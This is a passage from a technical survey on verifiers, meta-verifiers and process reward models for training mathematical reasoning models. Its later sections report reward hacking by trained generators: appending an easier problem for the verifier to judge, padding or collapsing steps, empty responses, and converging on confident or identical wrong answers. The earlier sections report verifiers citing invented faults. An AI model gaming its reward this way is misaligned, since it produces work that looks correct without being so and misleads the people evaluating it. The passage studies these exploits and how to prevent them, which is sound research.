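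Most arguments outside mathematics have no formal version. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest that test suites for code and simulators for science could serve in place of Lean wherever part of an argument has a result that a program can check. A simulator could check a predicted trajectory, for instance, but not the claim that an experiment measured the right quantity.

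## Can a verifier label its own harder training data?

Where no formal checker applies, people or models have to label new proofs. Experts can grade a first batch, but a verifier trained on it soon faces subtler errors, because the generator it rewards keeps improving. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had the verifier label the new proofs itself, and they used no human labels in the last two rounds of training. Their method relies on many readings of a proof, which can reveal a flaw that a single reading usually misses.

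### A verifier trained on expert scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

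The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of the faults it finds, and ends with a score s′. This makes it a critic, but its training labels apply to whole proofs, and individual steps come up only in the analysis. It learns by reinforcement learning. If the experts' score is s, the reward for an analysis in the right format is

1 − |s′ − s|.

The verifier can earn this reward in full while reporting an error that doesn't exist. For example, if the experts scored a proof 0 because its induction skips a case, the verifier gets the full reward for scoring it 0, even if it reports a division by zero that never happens instead.

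Models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 888 expert-annotated, university-level proofs. When the models' explanations also had to agree with the experts', the share of invalid proofs they correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. In debates run by Elasky and colleagues, reviews of the weakest pair of models classed 30% to 75% of the judge's correct rejections as lucky, meaning that the judge had done no work to justify them.

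### Checking the reported faults

To close the loophole, experts also graded a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. They judged whether the reported faults existed and whether those faults justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. They then added its grade, R_meta, to the verifier's reward:

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

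R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required format and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score backed by an invented fault now receives little or no reward. The improved verifier was trained on both kinds of expert grades, so one model can do both jobs.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Training had rewarded the verifier for raising these ratings, so part of the rise may reflect what this particular meta-verifier accepts. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the analyses became more trustworthy without the verifier getting better at telling good proofs from bad.

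Kong and colleagues did see better verdicts in a similar experiment when they also rewarded the verifier for its explanations. That verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for one rewarded only for its verdicts. However, the test had only 94 proofs, and their meta-verifier could compare each explanation with an expert's written analysis.

### The automatic labelling rule

The verifier's score then serves as the reward for a generator, which writes a proof followed by its own analysis of the proof. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the analysis for 24%. A generator that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why it fails can still receive 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is perfect receives 0. As the generator improves, it writes proofs whose flaws the verifier often misses in a single reading, and these are the proofs that most need labels.

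At first, experts labelled them with the help of several analyses per proof. Shao and colleagues then automated the process:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, meaning one with a score of 0 or 0.5, the model makes m meta-checks. The analysis is valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that lowest score as its label.
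4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the proof gets the label 1.
5. In every other case, the developers discard the proof or send it to experts.

Suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2. Five analyses score a proof 1, one scores it 0.5, and two score it 0. If the meta-checks confirm both analyses that scored it 0, the label is 0. If they confirm only one of those two, the proof gets no label. If they reject all three analyses that scored it below 1, the label is 1.

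Unlike this rule, a majority vote would have given the proof a 1 in every case. Majority votes fail on subtle flaws because most readings miss them. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on olympiad proofs. Adding more readings hardly changed the results of majority voting, but it kept improving the results of rejecting a proof if any reading found a flaw.

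If each analysis finds a flaw with probability p, independently of the others, all n analyses miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance that one analysis finds the flaw | All 8 miss it | All 64 miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The method is most useful for flaws like the one in the second row, which a single analysis misses nine times in ten but at least one of 64 analyses almost always finds. If enough meta-checks confirm the finding to satisfy the rule, the label is correct, and training on it can teach the verifier to find similar flaws in one reading. This works because the verifier sometimes finds the flaw on its own. In the last row it never does, so the proof gets the label 1, and training makes the verifier more confident in its mistake. It is also optimistic to assume that the analyses are independent,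 since readings by one model share many of their errors, just as step votes do.

More analyses also mean more false alarms. Suppose each analysis of a sound proof has a 5% chance of reporting a fault that isn't there, always with the same score. With 64 analyses, 96% of sound proofs would have at least one false alarm, so rejecting a proof for any reported fault would reject almost everything. If the meta-checks remove 95% of the false alarms, about 15% of sound proofs would still have at least one. Requiring two valid analyses instead of one would reduce the share of sound proofs with a wrong label to about 1% and leave another 14% unlabelled.

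A label of 0 or 0.5 requires a specific fault that the meta-checks confirmed, while a label of 1 means only that the search found none. Soundness errors will therefore be concentrated among the proofs labelled 1, whereas the errors in Lean's labels are concentrated among the steps marked incorrect.

### What the experts graded

Shao and colleagues report strong results in competitions. Experts graded some of the proofs, and the system's own verifier graded the others.

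| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
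| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas | Own verifier |
| 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist | Higher scores after more rounds of self-revision | Own verifier |

The last two rows are weak evidence. The generator had been trained to write proofs that this verifier, or an earlier version of it, would accept, while GPT-5 and Gemini had not. On the shortlist problems, the verifier may also have missed the same flaws that the generator missed when it revised its proofs.

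The contest results are much better evidence, but they are evidence for the whole system rather than its labels. For each problem, the system kept a pool of proofs, initially 64, and wrote 64 analyses to check each one. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The experts then read only the highest-scoring proof. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the generator typically identified real faults in its own proof. This suggests that the checks make few soundness errors at this level, although the three contests had only 24 problems in total.

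None of this shows how accurate the automatic labels were. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks found the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they don't give the rate of agreement. They also don't report the values of n, m and k, the number of proofs and analyses that experts graded, or the share of new proofs that the rule left unlabelled. That share matters because the disputed proofs are probably the hardest. They don't compare verifiers trained with and without the automatic labels either, so it's unclear how much the last two rounds contributed.

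### Is a reported fault easier to check than to find?

The labelling rule assumes that a model can check a reported fault more reliably than it can find one. Shao and colleagues say that checking is easier and that models learn it from fewer examples, but they give no measurements.

A good argument for the assumption is that a verifier has to search the whole proof to find a fault, but can check a reported one by looking at a single place. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires critics to support each complaint with a witness, meaning evidence that a checker with limited time can evaluate. For the false factorization x² − 2x − 8 = (x − 4)(x − 2), the witness could be x = 0. A checker who hadn't noticed the error could still confirm that this makes the left side −8 and the right side 8.

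Complaints about missing justification are harder to settle because the checker has to decide whether the gap is easy to fill, which may require as much skill as writing the proof. Strong models have trouble with this. Kong and colleagues examined 95 cases in which GPT-5.5 had rejected a valid proof and judged 94 of the rejections too strict. The model often treated conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. The omissions were real, so a meta-check that tested only whether the reported fault existed would have confirmed the complaints about them.

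Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption directly in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They asked gpt-oss-120b to judge whole solutions to research-level problems, and then to judge whether a specific proposed fault made a solution invalid. On the ranking measure that Kamoi and colleagues used for FoVer, where guessing scores 0.5, the model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed faults. The two figures come from different sets of items, so task difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

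The complete method, OSVerify, gives a fairer comparison because it ends in a verdict on the whole solution. A model looks for faults in the full text and then in smaller and smaller parts. A second prompt has a model judge whether each proposed fault is real and serious, and one confirmed fault is enough to reject the solution. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones.

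| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | Research-level problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on whole solutions | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained fault-checker | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Extra votes could not have closed the gap, because the benefit levelled off as Nie and colleagues added votes. Some of OSVerify's advantage may come from reading the solution in parts rather than from checking faults separately.

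The fault-checker in the last row was trained without expert grades of individual faults. If a solution was valid, every fault that the model proposed counted as false or minor. If a solution was invalid, the untrained checker judged each proposed fault five times with the reference answer in view, and the fault counted as serious if at least three judgments agreed. The remaining faults were discarded. This is a cheaper way to train a meta-verifier, but it needs reference answers and solutions already known to be valid or invalid.

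A meta-verifier's task is much easier with a reference. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier was also gpt-oss-120b. It agreed with human assessments of other models' explanations 96.7% of the time when it had an expert's analysis to compare against, but it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs when it judged the proofs without that analysis. The 96.7% therefore doesn't show how well a meta-verifier does on new proofs, which have no expert analysis. Wu and Raghunathan also gained little from using a general-purpose model as a meta-verifier.

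How much a meta-verifier has to correct depends on the verifier. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which a model reported a fault in an olympiad proof that human graders had marked correct. For the small model Qwen3-30B, 18 of the 20 reports were nonsense. For GPT-5, only 2 of 20 were nonsense, 9 concerned minor errors, and 9 identified critical errors that the graders had missed. So labels based on many readings by a strong model could be more accurate than the human grades the model learned from. The sample is small, though, and the reviewers read each report before judging whether it was right.

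A meta-verifier also reads the complaint first, which can mislead it. According to Elasky and colleagues, models often accept the framing of the claim they are supposed to check, including its breakdown of the problem. In one set of cases where critics wrongly endorsed an answer, 85% to 100% of the reviews found that the critic had done this. If the complaint misstates what a theorem requires, a meta-verifier may check the proof against that misstatement and confirm a fault that isn't there.

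### Flaws that every reading misses

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA have since measured how often repeated checks fail together. Their paper, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describes a system they built for the 2026 olympiad, which largely reuses the search procedure and rewards of DeepSeekMath-V2. They fine-tuned one version of their Nemotron model on synthetic data that included 236,360 verifications and 52,016 meta-verifications. The filters they describe removed malformed examples and some of the lowest-scoring ones, but did not test whether the judgments were right. They used reinforcement learning to train another version to write proofs.

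They then tested the models as verifiers on 300 difficult proofs. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which proofs were correct. Each Nemotron version judged every proof eight times. The rules below differ in how many of those judgments had to be full marks.

| Verifiers | Full marks needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
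| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

Combining differently trained verifiers helped because they made different mistakes. The fine-tuned version alone accepted eight incorrect proofs, and the reinforcement-learning version rejected six of them. But requiring unanimous approval also led the panel to reject about four in five correct proofs. This is acceptable in a search, where a rejected proof remains available for revision, but it would be a poor way to label training data. It also shows why the DeepSeek rule requires each complaint to be checked before it counts.

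One of the two remaining errors was minor. The other involved a proof that relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached a result that a counterexample disproves, yet it received full marks in all 24 judgments. More readings by the same models would probably not have caught the flaw. The jury gave the proof 0, so models from other companies could detect a flaw that every Nemotron version missed.

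Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, just above the gold-medal threshold of 29. The system's own verifier and the outside jury had each estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems, on which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this small overestimate to a blind spot that the verifier and the jury share.

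### Starting with fewer expert labels, or none

Models graded their own training data before DeepSeekMath-V2. In the Self-Rewarding method of 2024, one model writes several responses to an instruction, scores them, and trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The method does not train the model to score. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, a meta-judge that compares the model's own judgments, so that the model also learns to judge better without additional human feedback. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), the model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on one automatic chatbot test and from 20.6% to 29.1% on another. Its judgments also agreed more closely with those of people and of GPT-4.

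Those tests measure how well a model follows instructions, and a model did the grading. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods do poorly in mathematics. A preferred judgment may be wrong, and nothing in the loop checks for this. DeepSeekMath-V2 has the same three roles but bases two of them on expert grades, at least at the start. *CoVerRL* uses no expert grades and takes its first labels from majority votes.

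Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, tried starting from a very small set of labels. Using a tiny model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, they proceeded as follows:

1. The model solves 200 problems with known answers, and each solution gets the label "true" or "false" depending on its final answer.
2. A copy of the model learns to predict these labels.
3. The original model solves 100,000 problems without known answers, and the copy judges the solutions.
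4. Among the solutions judged true, they keep the tenth about which the copy is most certain, as measured by the entropy of its output.
5. The original model trains on these 2,911 solutions and the 200 labelled problems.

Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 30.1%, compared with 26.6% after training on the 200 labelled problems alone and 30.6% with 3,000 labelled problems. Both filters seem to matter, since training on all 100,000 solutions gave 25.6% and training on every solution judged true gave 27.4%. But the test had 500 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The method used another 500 problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, so it needed more than 200 labels.

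The verifier in this experiment never trains on its own labels, and the new problems come from the same collection as the old ones. Keeping only the most certain verdicts probably also favours easy problems. The result suggests that a small verifier can use a few answers to label many similar problems, which is a more modest achievement than labelling harder ones.

In 2026, two teams replaced the experts' scores for proofs altogether. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label proofs, and they expect their labels to improve as models get better at writing formal proofs. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between models. DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The researchers kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed.

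They then had people audit the labels in batches, each containing proofs from one source of problems, one prompting method and one generator. People checked a small sample of each batch in up to three rounds, and the researchers discarded the batch if the labels' agreement with the human verdicts fell below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third. The audit took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling the roughly 20,000 proofs by hand. The 32-billion-parameter verifier trained on this data judged 82.4% of 238 human-labelled proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training.

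Of the 30 batches, 12 failed the audit, even though three different models had agreed on every label in them. In the 18 that passed, the labels agreed with people 94.3% of the time, which is somewhat inflated because the audit had already removed the worst batches. Unanimous verdicts from models are therefore reliable for only some kinds of proof, and people had to check the labels to find out which. An audit of this size would have cost little compared with training DeepSeekMath-V2, and publishing an agreement rate for each type of problem would have shown where its automatic labels could be trusted.

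## What happens when a generator is trained against the verifier?

When a developer uses a verifier as the reward for training a generator, the solutions the verifier has to judge change during training, whereas those in a benchmark are fixed. The generator writes several solutions to each problem, the verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This favours correct solutions, but also any wrong ones that the verifier scores highly.

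Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one kind of solution, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the generator's outputs. A benchmark the size of ProcessBench would contain about three such solutions, so they would hardly affect the score. But if each training update raises the odds of this kind of solution by 10%, it will make up half of the outputs after about 73 updates. The verifier will then wrongly accept half of the generator's solutions, even though the verifier itself hasn't changed.

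A verifier that scores higher on a benchmark can be worse for training a generator. On ProcessBench, the PRM that Rahman and colleagues trained to give only marks scored slightly higher than their critic, which explains each mark. But the generator trained with the critic as its reward averaged 41.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 34.0% for the one trained with the marks-only PRM. The critic may have worked better because reasoning before giving a verdict makes it harder to fool. This is likelier than Rahman and colleagues' view that its explanations provided richer feedback, since the generator received only a yes-or-no verdict.

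### A critic that beat reference answers

Rahman and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator. They first fine-tuned it on 113,000 worked solutions so that it would separate its steps clearly. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 17,000 other problems, with 16 solutions to each. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it had the right format and the verifier's final verdict was "yes", and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they also ran RLVR with reference answers.

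The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The first column, which the paper emphasizes, uses the model's single most likely solution to each problem. The second averages over 16 sampled solutions.

| Reward | Most likely solution | Average of 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Reference answers | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Marks-only PRM | 44.1% | 40.3% |
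| Critic | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The critic's lead over reference answers is about the same in both columns, so it is probably real. The marks-only PRM's tiny lead disappears with more samples.

The result doesn't mean that reference answers are a poor reward. The critic learned from the judgments of a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, so it can pass on some of that model's mathematical ability. It can also reject a right answer that rests on bad reasoning.

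### Exploits and remedies

The critic's success also depended on strict format rules. Without them, the generator learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different problem that it could solve. The verifier judged the appended problem and accepted the solution. With either PRM, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. A verifier that gave only an overall verdict was not exploited until about step 400. A mechanical check fixed the problem by requiring the solution to contain one answer section and one boxed answer, with nothing after them.

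Rahman and colleagues found two more exploits when they tried to reward individual steps. One version of the reward was

r = 0.6 · y + 0.4 · k / n,

where y is 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't, and k is the number of the n steps that it marks correct. A rejected solution with one wrong step out of ten earns 0.36. If the generator spreads the nine correct steps over 39, it earns 0.39 with the same mistake.

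That small difference matters because the training method compares each reward with the others in its group of 16 solutions and divides by the spread within the group. If all 16 get the same verdict, only the share of correct steps distinguishes them, so it acts as the whole reward. In one example, a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions broken into several steps.

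Another version, adapted from earlier work, gave each step a reward of +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps. The generator learned to put its whole solution in a single step, which earned the full +1 if the verifier accepted it.

The best version used the marks only as a filter. It reinforced only the steps marked correct in good solutions and discouraged only the steps marked incorrect in bad ones. This gave 44.0% on the three tests, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But without a penalty on extra steps, it also led to longer and longer solutions, in which the critic marked few steps as wrong.

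The researchers could recognize all these exploits because they had test problems with known answers. On unsolved problems, a developer would see the reward rise and would have to read the solutions to find out why.

Some exploits depend on the reward being a graded score. The value network that Li and colleagues used as a reward gives longer solutions lower scores, even when the problem and outcome are the same. Training on the raw score made solutions 73% shorter within 100 steps. When the score was corrected for length, accuracy on the 2026 AIME reached 29.2%, compared with a peak of 25.0% for training with answer checks, but then declined as the generator exploited the remaining bias.

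Reducing the corrected score to pass or fail kept training stable for more than 300 steps, because the generator gained nothing by raising a score that already passed. The generator's average on four test sets rose from 40.0% to 41.1%, compared with 41.8% after training with answer checks. Neither reward improved the generator much, so their similar results are weak evidence that the two are equally good. A pass-or-fail reward also can't help when the verifier passes a wrong solution, as it did with the appended problems.

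### The verifier trained on human labels failed first

Gadetsky and colleagues compared their unsupervised PRM with a supervised counterpart trained on PRM800K's human labels. They used each as a reward for three Qwen generators, running each combination three times for up to 532 updates. The reward for a solution was roughly its lowest step score. In some runs, they added a reward for matching the reference answer on 10% of the data. Earlier researchers had recommended this safeguard because they considered reward hacking inevitable with a PRM alone.

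The table gives average accuracy on three test sets. An asterisk means that at least one run collapsed, in which case the researchers tested the last version of the generator saved before the collapse.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 52.6% | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| Supervised PRM | collapsed too early to test | 45.8%* | collapsed too early to test |
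| Supervised PRM and some reference answers | collapsed too early to test | 46.5%* | 47.2%* |
| Unsupervised PRM | 54.3% | 47.3% | 48.6%* |
| Unsupervised PRM and some reference answers | 54.1% | 47.2% | 48.2%* |

Training with the supervised PRM collapsed in fewer than 50 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred on the 1.5B model. The generator wrote empty or nearly empty responses, sometimes only line breaks, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Adding some reference answers didn't prevent this, and in one case the collapse came earlier. With the unsupervised PRM, both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training without any sign of reward hacking.

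On Qwen2.5-7B, the generator eventually exploited both PRMs. With the supervised PRM, it began writing empty responses after about 30 updates. With the unsupervised PRM, it began writing one correct opening step and then stopping after about 100 updates. For example, when asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that 2n − 7 must be either 3 or −3, and the PRM scored this response 0.99.

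The step is valid, so a verifier that checks only validity is right to accept it. The problem is using validity as the whole reward, because a solution also has to reach an answer. Rewarding the lowest step score makes this worse, since adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. More accurate step labels wouldn't remove this exploit, but a separate check that the solution reaches an answer probably would.

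### Why did the unsupervised PRM hold out longer?

The two PRMs differ in their labels and in their training method, which was imitation for the supervised PRM and reinforcement learning for the unsupervised one. To separate the effects of these differences, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM to imitate labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. When they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, the empty responses disappeared, but the generator still exploited the PRM, this time by writing its full solution as one long step.

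The researchers conclude that the type of reward hacking depends mainly on the pattern of labels, not on the training method. The evidence supports this for empty responses, but they don't identify exactly what in the human labels led the PRM to score those responses so highly. They ran this test on only one generator, which eventually exploited all three PRMs, so the test doesn't show why the two Qwen2.5-Math models never exploited the unsupervised PRM, or whether they would have with longer training.

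The experiment also supports only a limited conclusion about human labels, because it tested one supervised PRM, trained on PRM800K's solutions, which probably included no empty ones. Adding a few hundred empty or unfinished solutions labelled as failures might have prevented the collapse. Still, the experiment is good evidence that accurate labels on ordinary solutions don't make a PRM safe to use as a reward.

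The collapses were easy to notice without reference answers, because the reward jumped, the responses became much shorter, and the generator moved sharply away from its original behaviour. A developer who saw these signs could stop training and go back to an earlier version. An exploit that left the length and style of solutions unchanged would be much harder to detect.

### Rewarding the majority answer

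A developer can also train a generator without a separate verifier by rewarding agreement among the generator's own answers. In *TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Zuo and colleagues (2025) sampled several solutions to each problem, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the solutions that reached it.

Rewarding solutions that give the most common answer can work well at first. If that answer is right, the rewards are the same as those based on the reference answer. Even if it is wrong, many of the rewards can still be right. Suppose that of 16 solutions, five give the same wrong answer, three give the correct one and eight give other wrong answers. The five are wrongly rewarded and the three correct solutions get nothing, but the reward is right for the other eight, which also get nothing.

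The reward is highest when all 16 answers are the same, whether or not they are right. On a problem where the model usually makes the same mistake, each update makes that mistake more common. The model can also raise its reward by varying its answers less, even to the point of giving the same answer to every problem. Gadetsky and colleagues had to close the same loophole in their joint score.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training on majority answers improved the model's reasoning for a time, but with prolonged training the model learned to maximize the reward and its accuracy suddenly collapsed. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern with 16 solutions per problem. Accuracy initially kept pace with RLVR, then collapsed after 150 steps, when the generator had learned to write identical wrong answers. They cite *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*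 (2026), another paper led by Rahman, for the same failure.

Rewarding confidence instead of agreement has a similar weakness. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2026) introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for being certain of its own output. Rahman and colleagues found that the reward rose steadily while accuracy collapsed after 150 steps, because the model had learned to be confident in wrong answers.

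Their PRMs also came from votes, but a different model had produced those votes before the generator's training began, so the generator couldn't change them by changing its own answers. With majority-answer rewards, the generator produces both the solutions and the answers used to grade them, so the grading gets worse as the solutions do. A frozen verifier avoids this feedback loop, though the generator can still learn to exploit mistakes the verifier already makes.

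### Gains from random rewards

A rise in accuracy doesn't always mean that the reward contained useful information. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH problems by nearly as much as correct rewards did, but did little for Llama and OLMo models. Reinforcement learning probably made the Qwen model use a way of reasoning that it had already learned in pretraining. Some reported gains also look large because researchers measured the original model's accuracy incorrectly, according to *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025).

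Both problems matter here because nearly all the evidence in this section comes from Qwen models. If a new reward raises a Qwen model's accuracy by ten points, random rewards might have produced much of the same gain. A convincing experiment therefore needs a run with random rewards, a second model family, or preferably both.

As a random control, Rahman and colleagues rewarded each solution with 50% probability regardless of its content, and accuracy stayed at its starting level of 29.7% on three tests. So in their set-up, the critic's gains came from its verdicts. Their generator had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions, which may have brought out the useful habits and left nothing for random rewards to add.

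Gadetsky and colleagues compared their PRMs with reference-answer rewards but not with random rewards, so part of the improvement over the original models may not have come from the PRM. The comparison between rewards is safer, because a gain that any reward would bring should appear in every row of the table. But this comparison doesn't show that the unsupervised PRM would work as well for a generator from another family.

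### A verifier that learns from its mistakes

In all the experiments with learned verifiers so far in this section, the verifier stayed fixed while the generator learned, so an exploit that worked once could work thousands of times. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids this by retraining its verifier on the generator's newest proofs. Balcan and colleagues study in theory what such continued learning can achieve, but they assume that every correction is right.

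One theoretical approach treats the verifier as an online learner, meaning that it learns from a sequence of cases while already making decisions. In each round, the verifier sees a problem and a solution and predicts where the first wrong step is, or that there is none. An oracle then reveals the correct answer, and the verifier updates. Placing the first error too late counts as a soundness mistake, and placing it too early counts as a completeness mistake. The solutions can come in any order and from any source, including a generator that is searching for the verifier's weaknesses. The theory gives an upper bound on the total number of mistakes the verifier will ever make.

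The central assumption is that one verifier in a known class of n candidates is perfect. A learner that follows the majority of the candidates not yet ruled out makes at most log₂ n mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. For a million candidates, that is at most 19 mistakes, any of which could be soundness mistakes.

A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject whenever a single remaining candidate would reject. It can then need up to n − 1 completeness mistakes, each of which may rule out only one candidate. Balcan and colleagues study the cases in between by giving the learner a budget of k soundness mistakes. The total number of mistakes is then at most the largest m for which

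C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ n,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For a million candidates, this gives:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes in total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 19 or more | 19 |

Allowing one soundness mistake can make learning far easier. In the simplest example, each candidate rejects exactly one step, and no two reject the same one. A learner allowed no soundness mistakes must reject every step until the oracle corrects it. If one mistake is allowed, the learner can accept every step until it accepts the single wrong one, which shows it which candidate is right.

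These upper limits hold for any class of a given size. For a particular class, the paper defines the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension as the number of mistakes an opponent can force by picking each new case after seeing how the learner responded to the previous ones. The opponent can declare either answer wrong as long as some candidate agrees with everything the oracle has revealed so far. The dimension equals the smallest limit on mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee within the budget.

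### Making a weak generator reliable

A verifier that makes few mistakes can turn a weak generator into a reliable one. Balcan and colleagues call a generator α-good on a problem if its next step is correct with probability at least α after any correct partial solution it has written. With α = 0.3, the generator might write a fully correct ten-step solution only once in about 170,000 attempts, since 0.3¹⁰ is about 0.000006.

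With a perfect verifier, the generator can retry each step until the verifier accepts one. The number of attempts needed at each step is about

(1/α) · ln(L/δ),

where L is the number of steps and δ is the acceptable chance of running out of attempts. For ten steps and δ = 0.01, 24 attempts per step are enough. The generator then needs at most 240 attempted steps to have at least a 99% chance of a correct solution. The same argument works for several generators if at least one of them is good enough at each step, so one might handle the algebra and another the geometry.

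A learned verifier isn't perfect, so the combined system gives up with "I don't know" if every attempt at a step is rejected. Let Mₛ and M_c be the limits on the verifier's soundness and completeness mistakes, and γ the share of problems on which the generator is α-good. After enough training problems, a number that grows at least in proportion to (Mₛ + M_c)/ε, the following hold with high probability:

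- The system gives a wrong solution on at most a fraction ε · Mₛ / (Mₛ + M_c) of new problems.
- It says "I don't know" on at most a fraction (1 − γ) + ε + δ.

If the verifier makes at most one soundness mistake and 99 completeness mistakes, and ε = 0.1, wrong solutions come up on at most 0.1% of problems. This bound is the formal reason to prefer a strict verifier.

The guarantee about the combined system applies to new problems from the same source as the training problems. It assumes that the generator's weights don't change, although the generator may respond to the verifier's earlier verdicts. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over. The limit on total mistakes still holds because it covers any sequence of solutions.

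Being α-good also requires that every correct partial solution can be completed. Balcan and colleagues note that this requirement fits best when the oracle checks for progress as well as logic. If it checks only logic, a generator could fill its solution with valid but pointless steps. Qwen2.5-7B similarly earned a high score for an opening step that made no progress toward a solution.

### When the verifier's rejections change the generator

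A cheaper approach would be to record a generator working with an expert verifier and train a new verifier on the recordings. Balcan and colleagues prove that this can fail, however the new verifier learns from them. Their proof uses a generator that behaves differently after someone rejects a correct step:

1. In the recordings, the expert never rejects a correct step, so the generator always behaves normally.
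2. The new verifier hasn't seen every kind of step, so it sometimes rejects a correct one.
3. The generator then changes its behaviour. Half the time, it proposes one particular wrong step that almost certainly never appeared in the recordings.
4. The new verifier can't distinguish this step from the many correct steps that it also hasn't seen. It must either reject unfamiliar steps in general, and so reject many correct ones, or risk accepting this one.

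A completeness error (rejecting a correct step) has led to a soundness error (accepting a wrong one). With m recordings, the new verifier either rejects correct steps at a constant rate, however large m is, or accepts wrong steps at a rate of at least a constant times d/m, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the candidate verifiers are. A verifier that trains on the consequences of its own verdicts, with an oracle correcting it, can reduce its soundness error to roughly 1/m, with a completeness error of roughly d/m. For d = 100, this could mean about a hundred times fewer soundness errors from the same data, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

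The proof uses an artificial generator, and the theorem shows only that training on recordings can fail, not that it usually does. But real generators plausibly behave similarly. For example, a model told that its correct factorization is wrong may abandon a good approach and try something strange. A fixed training set such as PRM800K contains few, if any, steps written in response to mistaken rejections by the verifier being trained.

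### Who supplies the correct labels?

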